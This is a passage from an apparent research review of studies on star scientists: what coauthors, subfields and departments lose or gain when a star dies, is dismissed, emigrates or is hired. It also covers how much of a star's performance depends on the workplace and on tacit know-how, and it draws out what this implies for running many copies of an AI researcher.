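| | Average productivity | High productivity |
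|---|---|---|
| **High helpfulness** | Maven (28 scientists) | All-star (35) |
| **Average helpfulness** | Nonstar (69) | Lone wolf (17) |

He then looked at the work their coauthors went on to publish without them. Compared with the death of a nonstar, the death of an all-star reduced coauthors' quality-weighted output by 16 percent, and the death of a maven reduced it by 14 percent. The death of a lone wolf had no detectable effect, even though lone wolves had published more than twice as many papers as mavens. The number of papers coauthors wrote fell no further than it did after a nonstar's death, but the papers appeared in less-cited journals and received fewer citations.

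The effect also depended on the kind of help. Oettl used keywords to separate thanks for suggestions and criticism from thanks for materials, tests or technical assistance. When coauthors lost someone known for criticism and advice, their performance fell by about 15 percent. The drop was smaller, about 10 percent, when they lost a source of materials such as cells and antibodies, perhaps because they could eventually find another supplier. Losing someone who gave routine technical help had no significant effect.

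Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of help, since authors may thank powerful people to please them. The results changed little when Oettl left out everyone who had served on the journal's editorial board, or ignored the coauthors' articles in that journal. Lone wolves might also have received authorship instead of thanks for their help, but they did not appear unusually often in the middle of author lists, where such credit would show up.

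The finding about lone wolves is less secure than the one about helpful scientists. It rests on 17 deaths, and the estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 6 percent to a gain of about 24 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all the coauthors of one lone wolf as independent cases. Oettl also could not limit the sample to sudden deaths, though the scientists' own output did not decline before they died.

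Still, the study points to a risk in choosing whom to copy. Companies judge AI systems mainly by their output, and by that standard a lone wolf looks almost as good as an all-star. A system chosen this way might do excellent work but little to help the people around it. On the other hand, a helpful scientist has time to criticize only so many drafts, and more copies of that scientist could criticize more of them.

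### What inventors lose when a partner dies

Stars are unusual people, and their coauthors may be too. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors instead. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger, and who had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents each. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then followed the co-inventors of both.

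Eight years after the death, the surviving partners earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or some $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15 percent. As in the study of medical stars, the effect built up slowly and did not fade.

Most of the loss in patents came from joint work that never happened. In the years after an inventor's death, the survivors' total number of patents fell by about 9 percent, but their patents without the dead partner fell by only about 3 percent. Among the medical scientists, by contrast, more than half of the loss was in papers written without the star. Stars seem to improve the work colleagues do without them, while ordinary inventors matter mainly to joint projects.

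Jaravel and colleagues explain the loss by "team-specific capital", meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. For example, two engineers who have built three devices together know which of them should check the calculations and how to read each other's half-finished notes. The evidence suggests that this capital builds up through working together, rather than coming from a good fit that existed from the start. Each additional year between a pair's first and last joint patents added about $1,060 to the survivor's annual loss of earnings, which averaged about $3,900.

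The loss was much larger when the inventor who died had been in the top 2 percent for citations. But it was still substantial when the two partners had been earning similar amounts, so it can't be explained entirely by brilliant inventors helping less brilliant ones.

The tax records do not give the cause of death, so some partners may have had warning of it. The results held when the economists left out people who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical costs.

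An AI system as skilled as an inventor would therefore still lack part of what made the inventor productive, because that part depends on a partnership. The system's owner might preserve some of it by copying the records of the joint work along with the model. But a thousand copies cannot all work closely with the same human partner.

Jaravel and colleagues also looked at inventors who had worked for the same employer as the person who died but had never shared a patent with them. These coworkers patented slightly more after the death, possibly because it improved their chances of promotion and their access to the firm's resources. This is one of the few hints in these studies about what happens when similar people work side by side. Inventors in the same firm seem partly to compete for the same resources, in which case adding one would raise the firm's total output by less than that inventor's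 own output. The effect is small, though, and it was measured after the loss of one employee, so it may not predict what would happen if a firm added a hundred.

### Outsiders enter the field

The physicist Max Planck said that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea by following whole fields instead of coauthors. It used 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, from a pool of 12,935 that again made up about 5 percent of the profession. Of these deaths, 41 percent were sudden and just over half followed a long illness. A long illness could have given stars time to arrange for a successor, but the main results held for both kinds of death.

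The fields in the study are very small. The economists took each paper that a star had published as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before the star's death. For each one, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the main index of medical research, to find all the papers on similar topics. For example, one of the stars, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how budding yeast forms spores. The algorithm found 72 related articles, which made up one subfield. For comparison, the economists built subfields the same way around papers by living stars, such as the biophysicist Alan Perelson's paper on the hepatitis C virus. These papers came from the same journal and year and had a similar number of authors and citations. In all, the economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

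After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers before the death, so these figures imply a net rise of about 5.4 percent (0.89 × 8.6 − 0.11 × 20.7). The direct estimate for the whole subfield was a rise of 5.2 percent, though it was too imprecise to rule out no change. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

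The newcomers' papers were also unusually well cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the top 1 percent of all medical articles by citations rose by about 38 percent, and the number in the next 4 percent rose by about 26 percent. The number of little-cited papers did not increase.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers worked on its central questions and brought in outside ideas. Their papers mostly cited work from outside the subfield, often recent, and relied less on the star's own papers. They did not usually overturn what the field believed. Azoulay and colleagues compare the change to a series of small revolutions that leave earlier approaches in place.

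### What had kept the outsiders out

The stars do not seem to have blocked newcomers deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited a journal. The economists think outsiders saw little point in challenging someone so eminent. In support of this, contributions by non-collaborators after a star's death rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more heavily cited stars and only about 4 percent in those of the less cited.

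Some subfields stayed hard to enter even after the star died. Among those that had lost one of the more eminent stars, outside contributions rose by about 22 percent where research topics were loosely connected and by about 7 percent where they were closely connected. Outside contributions rose less where authors mostly wrote with each other. The influence of the star's collaborators also mattered. Where few of them had served on NIH panels, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14 percent, but where more of them had, the number did not rise.

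These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. Deaths are close to random, but the features of a subfield are not, so a tightly knit subfield may differ from a loose one in many other ways. Several of the differences were also not statistically significant, although they all pointed in the same direction.

Azoulay and colleagues think that the stars' overall contribution was probably positive. They were more critical in the abstract of an earlier working paper, where they wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they draw no policy conclusion in the published article. The outsiders did not publish more in total after a star's death, because they had moved from work in other fields, and nobody knows what those fields lost. The subfields that grew most were ones where the star's work had already been losing momentum, so the star's last years are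 a poor guide to a whole career. The economists add that a new field may benefit from a leader who keeps people working on shared assumptions, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

They also warn against applying the results to sciences that depend on expensive, specialised equipment, where access rules probably favour insiders. Frontier AI research seems to be one of them, because an outsider with a better idea still needs a company's chips to test it.

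### Working close to a superstar

The surge of outside ideas after a star's death suggests that people close to the star may think too much like the star. In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in physics, using the journals of the American Physical Society. They defined superstars as the top 0.1 percent of authors by h-index. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Of about 292,000 authors, 303 had an h-index of at least 21, the cut-off for superstars.

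The study measured innovation by searching about 250,000 abstracts for pairs of terms that had never appeared together before. A paper scored one point for each new pair. Superstars scored about ten times as high as other authors, although scores also rose with the number of papers an author had published.

Physicists who often worked with superstars or cited them published more papers and received more citations than others, but they were no more innovative. Excluding papers coauthored with superstars, their publication and citation counts were no higher than other physicists' and sometimes lower. Their work was also more repetitive. For each superstar, the 10 percent of followers who cited that person most wrote papers 8 percent more similar to each other than those of the half who cited that person least.

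This evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths because physicists choose whom to work with and cite, and less original people may be drawn to superstars. New pairs of terms are also a crude measure of originality, because fashionable jargon can score highly while a decisive experiment described in familiar words scores nothing. Kelty and colleagues describe their result inconsistently, reporting "lower innovation" among connected scientists in the abstract but work that is no more innovative than the rest in the introduction. In one of their comparisons, the groups that cited superstars most were modestly more innovative. The safest conclusion is that closeness to a superstar brings more papers and citations without a clear gain in originality.

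### From one star fewer to one star more

All of this evidence concerns a star's effect on other people. The loss of a little over 5 percent excludes every paper that bore the star's name, as does Oettl's main measure. The study of subfields excludes the star's own papers both before and after the death, so a subfield could lose a brilliant series of experiments and still appear to have grown. The main reason to copy a top researcher is to get more of the researcher's own work, and these studies provide almost no evidence about its value.

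They also measure what coauthors and fields lose when a star dies, not what they would gain from a second star. That gain depends on what the coauthors had been getting from the first. If they had relied on a biologist for new ideas, an identical biologist would have added little. But if they had relied on the biologist to find flaws in their drafts, a second one could have done the same for another 47 people. Oettl's results suggest that losing the star's criticism accounts for a good part of the loss, which is encouraging for copying researchers who are good critics.

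The results for subfields are less encouraging for copying stars. After the death of a star who had dominated a small area, many of the most cited new papers came from people who had worked on something else and knew different things. A copy of the star would have lacked that different knowledge. It might have carried on the star's programme faster, which could be worth a great deal in a young field with plenty left to do. But in a subfield already losing momentum, a newcomer with a different background may well have been worth more than a second star.

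## What changes when an institution loses or gains stars?

A star's coauthors usually work at many universities, so their losses are weak evidence about the star's own department. The department keeps the post, the laboratory and the students, and can hire somebody else. Whether it recovers depends largely on whom it can attract. The best long-run evidence comes from Germany and Austria, where the Nazi regime dismissed many scientists and wartime bombs later wrecked many of the buildings where their former colleagues worked.

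### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

A 1933 German law dismissed people from public posts if they had a Jewish grandparent or if the regime considered them politically unreliable. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals in several studies. Onozuka (2012) explains in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of one of these studies, that between 13 and 18 percent of the university researchers in Waldinger's data lost their jobs in 1933 and 1934. The dismissed researchers had better records than average, and several were Nobel laureates. Some departments lost more than half of their scholars while others at the same university lost nobody, so economists can compare the badly affected departments with the rest.

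*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals, which changed departments' human capital (the skills of their staff), with the bombing of universities in the Second World War, which changed their physical capital (buildings and equipment). A department's research record had little to do with how many of its staff had Jewish grandparents or where the bombs fell, so both events work as natural experiments.

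When a department lost 10 percent of its human capital, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 when it lost 10 percent of its physical capital. Only the drop from losing human capital persisted. A standard deviation measures how widely output varies between departments. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the larger drop and the 48th after the smaller one.

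Losing stars hurt departments far more than losing other staff. In a working-paper version of the study, Waldinger estimated that losing one scientist from the top 5 percent lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, enough to move an average department down to between the 24th and 5th percentiles. He also found that bombed departments had caught up by 1961, while departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980. The published version confirms the figures of 0.2 and 0.05, the lasting effect of losing people and the much larger effect of losing stars, but the dates and the range for stars come only from the working paper.

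The two losses are not equivalent, so the comparison doesn't show that people matter four times as much as equipment. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so a department that lost 10 percent of its people lost more than 10 percent of its talent. A university with money can also put up a new building in a few years, but it can't reliably replace a Nobel laureate that way.

Buildings are also a poor proxy for the equipment that AI research needs. A mathematician whose institute had burned down could keep working in a borrowed room, and many chemists could probably find a bench elsewhere. Some sciences now depend on machines with no substitute, such as particle accelerators, and a researcher who needs to train a large AI model can do almost nothing without a computing cluster. Waldinger's result therefore cannot settle whether computing power or talent is scarcer in AI.

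The war in Ukraine is a more recent case, but it is harder to interpret. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers had fallen by about 10 percent. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 percent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction. Power cuts had also interrupted computers and experiments, so laboratories could lose the use of undamaged equipment. Because the country has lost people, buildings, electricity and foreign contacts all at once, we cannot tell from the fall in output how much each loss mattered.

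### Why departments declined when their remaining professors did not

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no sign that the number or quality of a scientist's local colleagues affected the scientist's own work. He used data on every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. Even losing very eminent colleagues made no difference, although the professors who stayed should have become less productive if losing a star did so much damage to a German department.

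An earlier version, *Peer effects in science* (2009), also looked at specialities within departments, such as all the theoretical physicists at one university, because a whole department may be too broad a group. A theoretical physicist may rarely talk to the experimentalists down the hall. The result was the same. But when a coauthor of average quality left, an average scientist's productivity fell by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Most of those dismissed soon emigrated, and afterwards they hardly ever worked with the colleagues who had stayed.

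This agrees with the evidence from stars' sudden deaths, after which coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than coauthors elsewhere. In both cases, working at the same institution as a star seems to have mattered much less than collaborating with one.

Doctoral students were an exception. In a 2010 study, Waldinger found that those who stayed in Germany did worse after eminent professors left. Another early version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that this is because young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university, so they depend on the people there. A student who had just started a thesis probably could not write to a colleague in Zurich for advice, as an established chemist in Göttingen could.

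So the professors who stayed were as productive as before, yet their departments did worse for decades. Both findings can be true because a department's output also depends on whom it hires next. Imagine ten professors, of whom one publishes 30 papers in a decade and the others 10 each, for a total of 120. When the star goes, the total drops to 90, even if the others publish as much as before. If the department could hire another star, it would soon be back at 120. But suppose good candidates had wanted to come because of the star, and the department can now replace retiring professors only with people who publish 8 papers each. Once all ten posts have changed hands, the total is 80.

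Waldinger attributes the large effect of losing stars to their key role in attracting other successful scientists. The timing supports this explanation. Nearly everyone who had been a professor in 1933 had retired or died by 1980, so the gap remaining then must have come largely through later hires and students.

The finding that the remaining professors suffered no loss needs the same caution as the result for local coauthors after sudden deaths. Gains in laboratory space, assistants or promotions could have hidden the effect of losing a colleague's advice. Teams also matter much more in science now than they did in the 1930s, so local colleagues may matter more too.

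### Departments that hire a star

American universities often try to improve a department by hiring a star. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, studied the effects of such hires in evolutionary biology. They followed 140 departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008, and 106 of these hired at least one star. They defined a star as a scientist whose citation-weighted output to date was above the 90th percentile. By this measure, stars produced about six times as much as other scientists.

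After the first star arrived, the rest of the department produced 46 percent more than before, adjusting for any change in the number of scientists. In an average department, that came to nearly 22 extra citation-weighted papers a year. This figure excludes the star's own output but includes papers that colleagues wrote with the star.

Agrawal and colleagues found that the arrival of a star did not detectably change the overall output of the scientists already in the department. But the average quality of new recruits, measured by the citation-weighted papers they had published before joining, rose by 64 percent. The rise began a year after the star arrived, and recruit quality had not been increasing before then.

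Incumbents' output did not change overall, but the results differed according to whether they had cited the star's work before the star arrived. The roughly 9 percent who had cited it became 96 percent more productive. The output of the other 91 percent fell by an estimated 16 percent or so, though this change was not statistically significant. Those who had cited the star had produced only about 6 percent of all incumbents' output before the arrival, so the total hardly changed even when they nearly doubled their output.

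Most of the gain for related incumbents seems to have come from writing papers with the star. Once Agrawal and colleagues controlled for the number of joint papers, the remaining effect was less than half as large and no longer significant. Any loss for the others may have come from competition for resources. For example, a department that has hired a specialist in bird evolution may use its next two vacancies and its new equipment fund for bird research, leaving less for colleagues who study moss.

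The economists describe this competition with a small model in which a department has a fixed number of posts to fill, some in the star's area and some outside it. The quality of the last person it manages to hire in the star's area is

quality = a(1 + s)A₁ + bA₂ − cH₁.

A₁ is the department's existing body of work in the star's area, A₂ is its work in other areas, and H₁ is the number of people it hires in the star's area. The star's work makes up a share *s* of A₁, which is zero if there is no star. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly each kind of work attracts candidates, and *c* measures how quickly quality falls as the department goes further down its list.

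A star helps a department hire better people for the same posts, and candidates in other areas also become somewhat more willing to come. But the best applicants now tend to be in the star's area, and because the number of posts is fixed, each extra hire there leaves one fewer post for other areas. Existing faculty in those areas can therefore be worse off even though the department as a whole has improved.

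The model also predicts that a star will make more difference to a weaker department, because the star's record is larger relative to the department's existing work. As predicted, output excluding the star's own work rose by about 76 percent outside the top 25 departments. It did not rise in the top 25, where incumbents seem to have become considerably less productive. A strong department can presumably attract good candidates without another star.

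These conclusions assume that the star caused the changes. Unlike the scientists whom the Nazis dismissed, stars choose where to work, and they may choose departments that are about to improve anyway. Output was flat in the years before a star arrived, which is evidence against stars joining departments that were already improving. But a large gift to the university might have paid for both the star and the better recruits. To check this, Agrawal and colleagues compared evolutionary biology with developmental biology at the same universities. After a star evolutionary biologist arrived, output in evolutionary biology rose by about 40 percent more than output in developmental biology, so a gift to the whole university cannot easily explain the result. A gift to the one department still could, and the economists advise caution.

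The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. *Why Stars Matter* (2014), an earlier version of the study by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, used 255 departments and found a 26 percent rise in productivity instead of 46 percent. They chose evolutionary biology partly because its researchers do not depend on access to a few specific facilities, as experimental particle physicists do. In a field that does, good researchers might move to be near the equipment rather than the star.

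The American and German evidence seems to disagree only about departures. When a star left an American department, the output of the remaining professors fell, as did the quality of new recruits. In Waldinger's German study, the remaining professors were unaffected. The growth of teamwork might explain the difference, or the American stars who resigned may have been leaving departments that were already in trouble.

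### Attracting and training other people

Much of a star's value to an institution therefore comes from the people who follow. This is a problem for the copying argument, which assumes that a copy would have whatever makes the star valuable. A star attracts colleagues partly through reputation and partly by being in one place. If anyone can rent an AI model over the internet, nobody has to move to a particular university to work with it. A company that keeps its best model to itself might attract researchers who want access, but it would need only one running copy to do so.

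This loss may matter less for science as a whole than it seems. The typical recruit in the American study had been publishing for almost ten years at another university, so these hires mostly moved researchers from one department to another. Agrawal and colleagues think their findings fit better with stars redistributing scientific output than with stars increasing the total. If so, total progress would lose little if a copy of a star attracted nobody.

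Alignment may be an exception, because it is a small field that could draw people from larger ones. If a respected physicist or computer scientist moves into alignment and ten able colleagues follow, alignment gains ten more researchers. Other fields lose them, but the move is still worthwhile to someone who thinks alignment is more urgent. Ten thousand copies of the same physicist might do a lot of research without persuading anyone to change fields.

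Training is harder to judge, because none of these studies can show how much of a mentor's value comes from teaching and how much from introductions. The German students lost something their remaining teachers could not replace, so this was a real loss rather than a transfer between universities. A copy with the star's knowledge could supply part of what they lost and, unlike most eminent professors, could read every student's draft on the day it was written. But it could not as easily introduce students to people who might offer them jobs, which matters if the students suffered because they lost their mentors' networks.

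### When a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated

After the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematics in several countries gained hundreds of exceptional researchers within a few years, a much larger change than one department hiring a star. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied how this affected mathematicians who were already in the United States.

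Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades. Soviet officials opened letters from abroad, and authors needed special permission to publish outside the country. As a result, the two communities had developed different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

More than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about 7 for the American mathematicians already there. They also knew things their new colleagues did not. The statistician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet mathematician, came from a community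 that had worked extensively on such problems, and Diaconis expected the two of them to solve it.

Borjas and Doran tested whether American mathematicians in Soviet specialities gained the most. They measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of fields, from 0 for no correlation to 1 for a perfect match, and then compared how people's output changed after 1992. Mathematicians in fields the Soviets had neglected served as the comparison group, since they had met few new ideas and few new rivals.

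American mathematicians in Soviet specialities became less productive. Moving from 0 to 1 on the overlap scale reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers from 1992 to 2008, when the average American mathematician published 6.8. The quarter with the most overlap also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that reached the top 10 percent by citations. Those who co-wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they did not produce more top papers than before.

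Younger mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, people whose fields perfectly matched the Soviets' were roughly three times as likely to stop publishing at any given time as people whose fields didn't overlap at all. Others moved to less productive universities. The émigrés' own students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but they made up only about 3 percent of the total. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet specialities did worse, and Borjas and Doran calculate that the average student was probably slightly worse off.

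The main reason appears to be that American universities did not create jobs for the newcomers. Departments that awarded doctorates in mathematics employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number fell in the leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle, and all refused. With so few new posts, an émigré who got a job often took it in place of a young American.

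Attention was also scarce. Journals have limited pages, and leading mathematicians can read only so many papers, so a fairly good theorem that would once have been read might now go unread. To separate this from competition for jobs, Borjas and Doran compared countries. Mathematicians in Soviet specialities lost more where many émigrés had settled. But they also lost more in countries whose mathematicians published mainly in international journals, and so competed with Soviet mathematicians wherever the latter lived. The clearest version of this comparison uses only ten countries, so it is suggestive at best.

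Borjas and Doran found no statistically significant difference between the total number of papers published and the number expected without the émigrés. Based on the Americans' records before 1992, they predicted that the Americans would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published about 8,870 and the émigrés added about 370, so the total was slightly lower than predicted. A different calculation, covering the longer period to 2008, put the total slightly higher than it would have been without the émigrés. Citations rose a little, also not significantly, so the new papers may have been somewhat better than the ones they replaced.

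This result is discouraging for the copying argument. Hundreds of stars arrived with knowledge that their hosts lacked, yet the total output of American mathematics stayed about the same. A copy of a researcher already working in a field would bring no such new knowledge. Its interests would also match the original's perfectly, and in the American data the losses were greatest among mathematicians whose interests were closest to the newcomers'.

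The comparison with copying AI researchers is limited in two ways. The number of mathematics jobs hardly changed, so the émigrés partly took other people's places, whereas a company that runs more copies of an AI researcher does not have to dismiss anyone. Also, the number of published papers is a poor measure of output when journals have limited space. Even if the émigrés had doubled the number of worthwhile theorems, the number of papers might have risen only slowly.

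AI copies do not need professorships or salaries, so the limit that most obviously harmed the Americans would not apply. The copies would still compete for chips and for human readers.

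## How much of a star's performance comes from the workplace?

A star who changes jobs keeps their skill, knowledge and reputation but leaves behind assistants, equipment and close colleagues. A department that hires a star may therefore get less than the star's record suggests. The size of that shortfall matters for the copying argument, which assumes that stars succeed because of what they carry with them. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing similar people in different workplaces and by tracking people who change jobs.

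### Similar computer scientists in different departments

Professors at famous universities publish more than professors elsewhere. This may be because famous universities hire better researchers, or because they make the people they hire more productive. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, tried to separate these explanations using the careers of 2,453 computer scientists at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs in the field.

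One study paired researchers of similar age, gender and subfield who had trained at similarly prestigious departments and published about as much before their first faculty job. One person in each pair took that job at a more prestigious department than the other. Across 194 pairs, that person published an average of 5.1 more papers in the first five years.

Where people had trained made no such difference to how much they published. In 359 pairs who worked at similarly prestigious departments, the person with the more prestigious doctorate published no more than the other. But in a smaller set of 129 pairs, the person with the more prestigious doctorate received about 300 more citations.

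The person at the more prestigious department published more in only 57.4 percent of pairs, so a better job often didn't lead to more publications.

Way and colleagues also checked whether prestigious departments are more productive because they choose more productive people or dismiss less productive ones. About 72 percent of recent recruits were still at their first department in 2017, and the figure was similar at every level of prestige, so dismissals could not explain much of the difference. Selection also looked weak, because for every ten places a department stood higher in the ranking, its recruits had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they arrived.

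That figure may understate selection. The middle of the top fifth of departments ranks about 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth, which would imply a gap of about 4.6 papers before hiring. The gap in the first five years after hiring was 17 papers. But people usually publish much less as students than as professors, so a difference in ability could easily produce a small gap at first and a large one later. Hiring committees also read candidates' papers and recommendation letters, and may notice promise that a publication count misses. Way and colleagues accept this possibility but would expect such promise to show in earlier publications too.

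Two other studies give more weight to the person. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, conclude that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued faculty. *The European research elite* (2025) examined highly productive academics in 11 countries and found that institutional factors were weak predictors of who belonged to this group. It suggests that some people have a "sacred spark", an inner drive towards research that they keep wherever they work. But it relied on data about academics' attitudes, behaviour and perceptions, and did not compare the same person in two settings.

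### Students and postdocs

Some of the researchers behind the computer science study then investigated what the better departments provide. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covers 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities between 2008 and 2017. It divides each professor's papers into those written with members of their own research group, mostly doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), and those written without them.

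In 12 of the disciplines, professors normally publish with their groups, and they averaged 1.92 papers a year. Professors in the other 13 averaged 1.05. Almost all of the difference came from papers written with group members, since both sets of professors wrote about the same number without them (0.74 and 0.78).

The most prestigious universities have many more of these junior researchers. Across the 12 disciplines, the top tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded juniors per professor as the bottom tenth, ranging from 1.4 times in psychology to 8.2 times in biology. Yet juniors at prestigious universities were hardly more productive than juniors elsewhere. Leading professors' groups published more mainly because they were bigger.

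Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that this extra labour explains only part of the dominance of professors at elite universities. With each step up from one tenth of institutions to the next, professors wrote an average of 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, so about two fifths of the advantage came from papers without junior coauthors. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that the professors owe their dominance to the extra labour and not to greater skill or insight, but the study counts papers without assessing their quality.

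Zhang and colleagues followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career to see whether the workplace determines the size of a research group. Three to four years later, professors who had moved to universities with more funded junior researchers had 0.9 more group members than similar professors who had moved to universities with fewer. This is good evidence that group size depends partly on the workplace. It is weaker evidence about output, because the researchers identified group members from the names on a professor's papers, so a professor who published more would tend to appear to have a larger group.

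The workplace may also have a different effect on important papers. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that professors trained abroad wrote more of the most cited 1 percent of papers than other professors in the United States. This difference almost vanished among professors in the same institution, field, rank and year, while their lead in total papers shrank much less, from 1.13 a year to 0.89. Where professors worked therefore seemed to matter more for the impact of their papers than for the number they wrote, although good institutions may simply hire people whose work has more impact.

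If Zhang and colleagues are even half right, a copy of a leading chemist would produce far less than the original if it had no students. But AI copies could do the students' work themselves. The finding therefore weakens the case for copying stars in particular and strengthens the case for adding almost any competent research workers. Zhang and colleagues expect output to rise in proportion to the number of workers, but *Research groups*, a study of ideal group size, found that the gains shrink as a group grows. It also found that postdocs produce more papers than doctoral students, so the workers' skill matters as well as their number.

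### Analysts and surgeons

Wall Street offers a cleaner test of whether stars still excel after changing employers, because much else stays the same when an analyst switches banks. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars once they appeared in the annual rankings of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asks money managers to score the analysts who have helped them most. In 1996 fewer than 5 percent of analysts made the list.

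Most analysts lived around New York. When they changed jobs, they usually kept covering the same industry and serving the same investors. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

Star analysts who changed banks performed about 20 percent worse on average, and they had not recovered five years later. The fall was largest for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Stars who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed put. Those who moved from a smaller bank to a bigger one often did no worse than before, but they did not improve. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch spent three days trying to get information that an assistant there would have found in less than an hour.

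Colleagues made a difference too. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that stars who moved alone were among the groups whose performance fell most. Those who brought teammates showed no significant decline, either at first or later.

Some of these stars would probably have slipped even without changing jobs, because somebody ranked first can only stay there or fall, and people often get their best job offers at their peak. Such a decline doesn't easily explain why the destination mattered so much, unless the analysts who were already declining were the ones who went to smaller banks. The rankings are also an imperfect measure of how well analysts judge companies, because they reflect responsiveness and service as well as good forecasts. An analyst with fewer salespeople could drop in the ranking without getting worse at forecasting.

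Women were an exception, Groysberg (2011) reports in *Transferable skills?*, and female stars often continued to thrive after a move. He suggests that they had relied less on internal networks, which men often dominated, and had chosen their new employers more carefully. How well a star performs after a move therefore seems to depend on how the star became successful.

Some surgeons work in several hospitals during the same few weeks, which allows an even closer comparison. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) measured heart surgeons' results by how many of their patients died. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved when the surgeon had recently done more operations there, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If practice had improved only a surgeon's manual skill, it should have helped at every hospital. Surgeons probably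 also learn how a particular team works, such as which nurse anticipates the next instrument.

Neither job is much like research. A surgeon depends minute to minute on the people in the room, whereas a mathematician can think alone for a week and then email a coauthor abroad. Researchers should therefore be able to move with less harm to their work than surgeons, which fits the evidence that German professors did no worse after losing eminent colleagues in their own departments. But a biologist may have spent five years building up a colony of mice that the next university cannot house. Client votes and survival rates also measure consistent performance, while a scientist can fail for years and still make a great discovery, so we can't infer much about the chance of a breakthrough from a 20 percent fall in average performance.

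### Know-how that nobody has written down

A workplace supplies tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on through personal contact because nobody has put it into words. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of scientists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. The sociologist Harry Collins traced how the know-how spread from the Quebec laboratory that built the first one, through American laboratories, to British ones.

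Somebody who built the laser from the circuit diagram alone would fail, because the diagram did not show that the capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, had to be close to the top electrode. The capacitor is big and heavy, so the natural place for it is on the bench, but then the wire to the electrode is too long. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and this stops the laser from working. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, as Collins explained in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*.

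Physicists had similar trouble with sapphire crystals. A group at Moscow State University measured how long a crystal kept vibrating, and the best Western experiments could not match its results. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, but the exact technique was too subtle to describe. Western scientists succeeded only after a team from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow.

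Machine learning also involves this kind of know-how. An experienced engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong before any alarm goes off, or know which results from small models tend not to hold in large ones. Much of this never appears in papers, partly because companies treat it as a trade secret. An AI system trained mainly on published text could therefore match a top researcher on every written test and still make the equivalent of the capacitor mistake.

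But copying has an advantage here. Once one AI agent has learned the trick and recorded it in a form that others can use, its owner can give the record to every copy, whereas each laboratory might have needed its own visit to Quebec.

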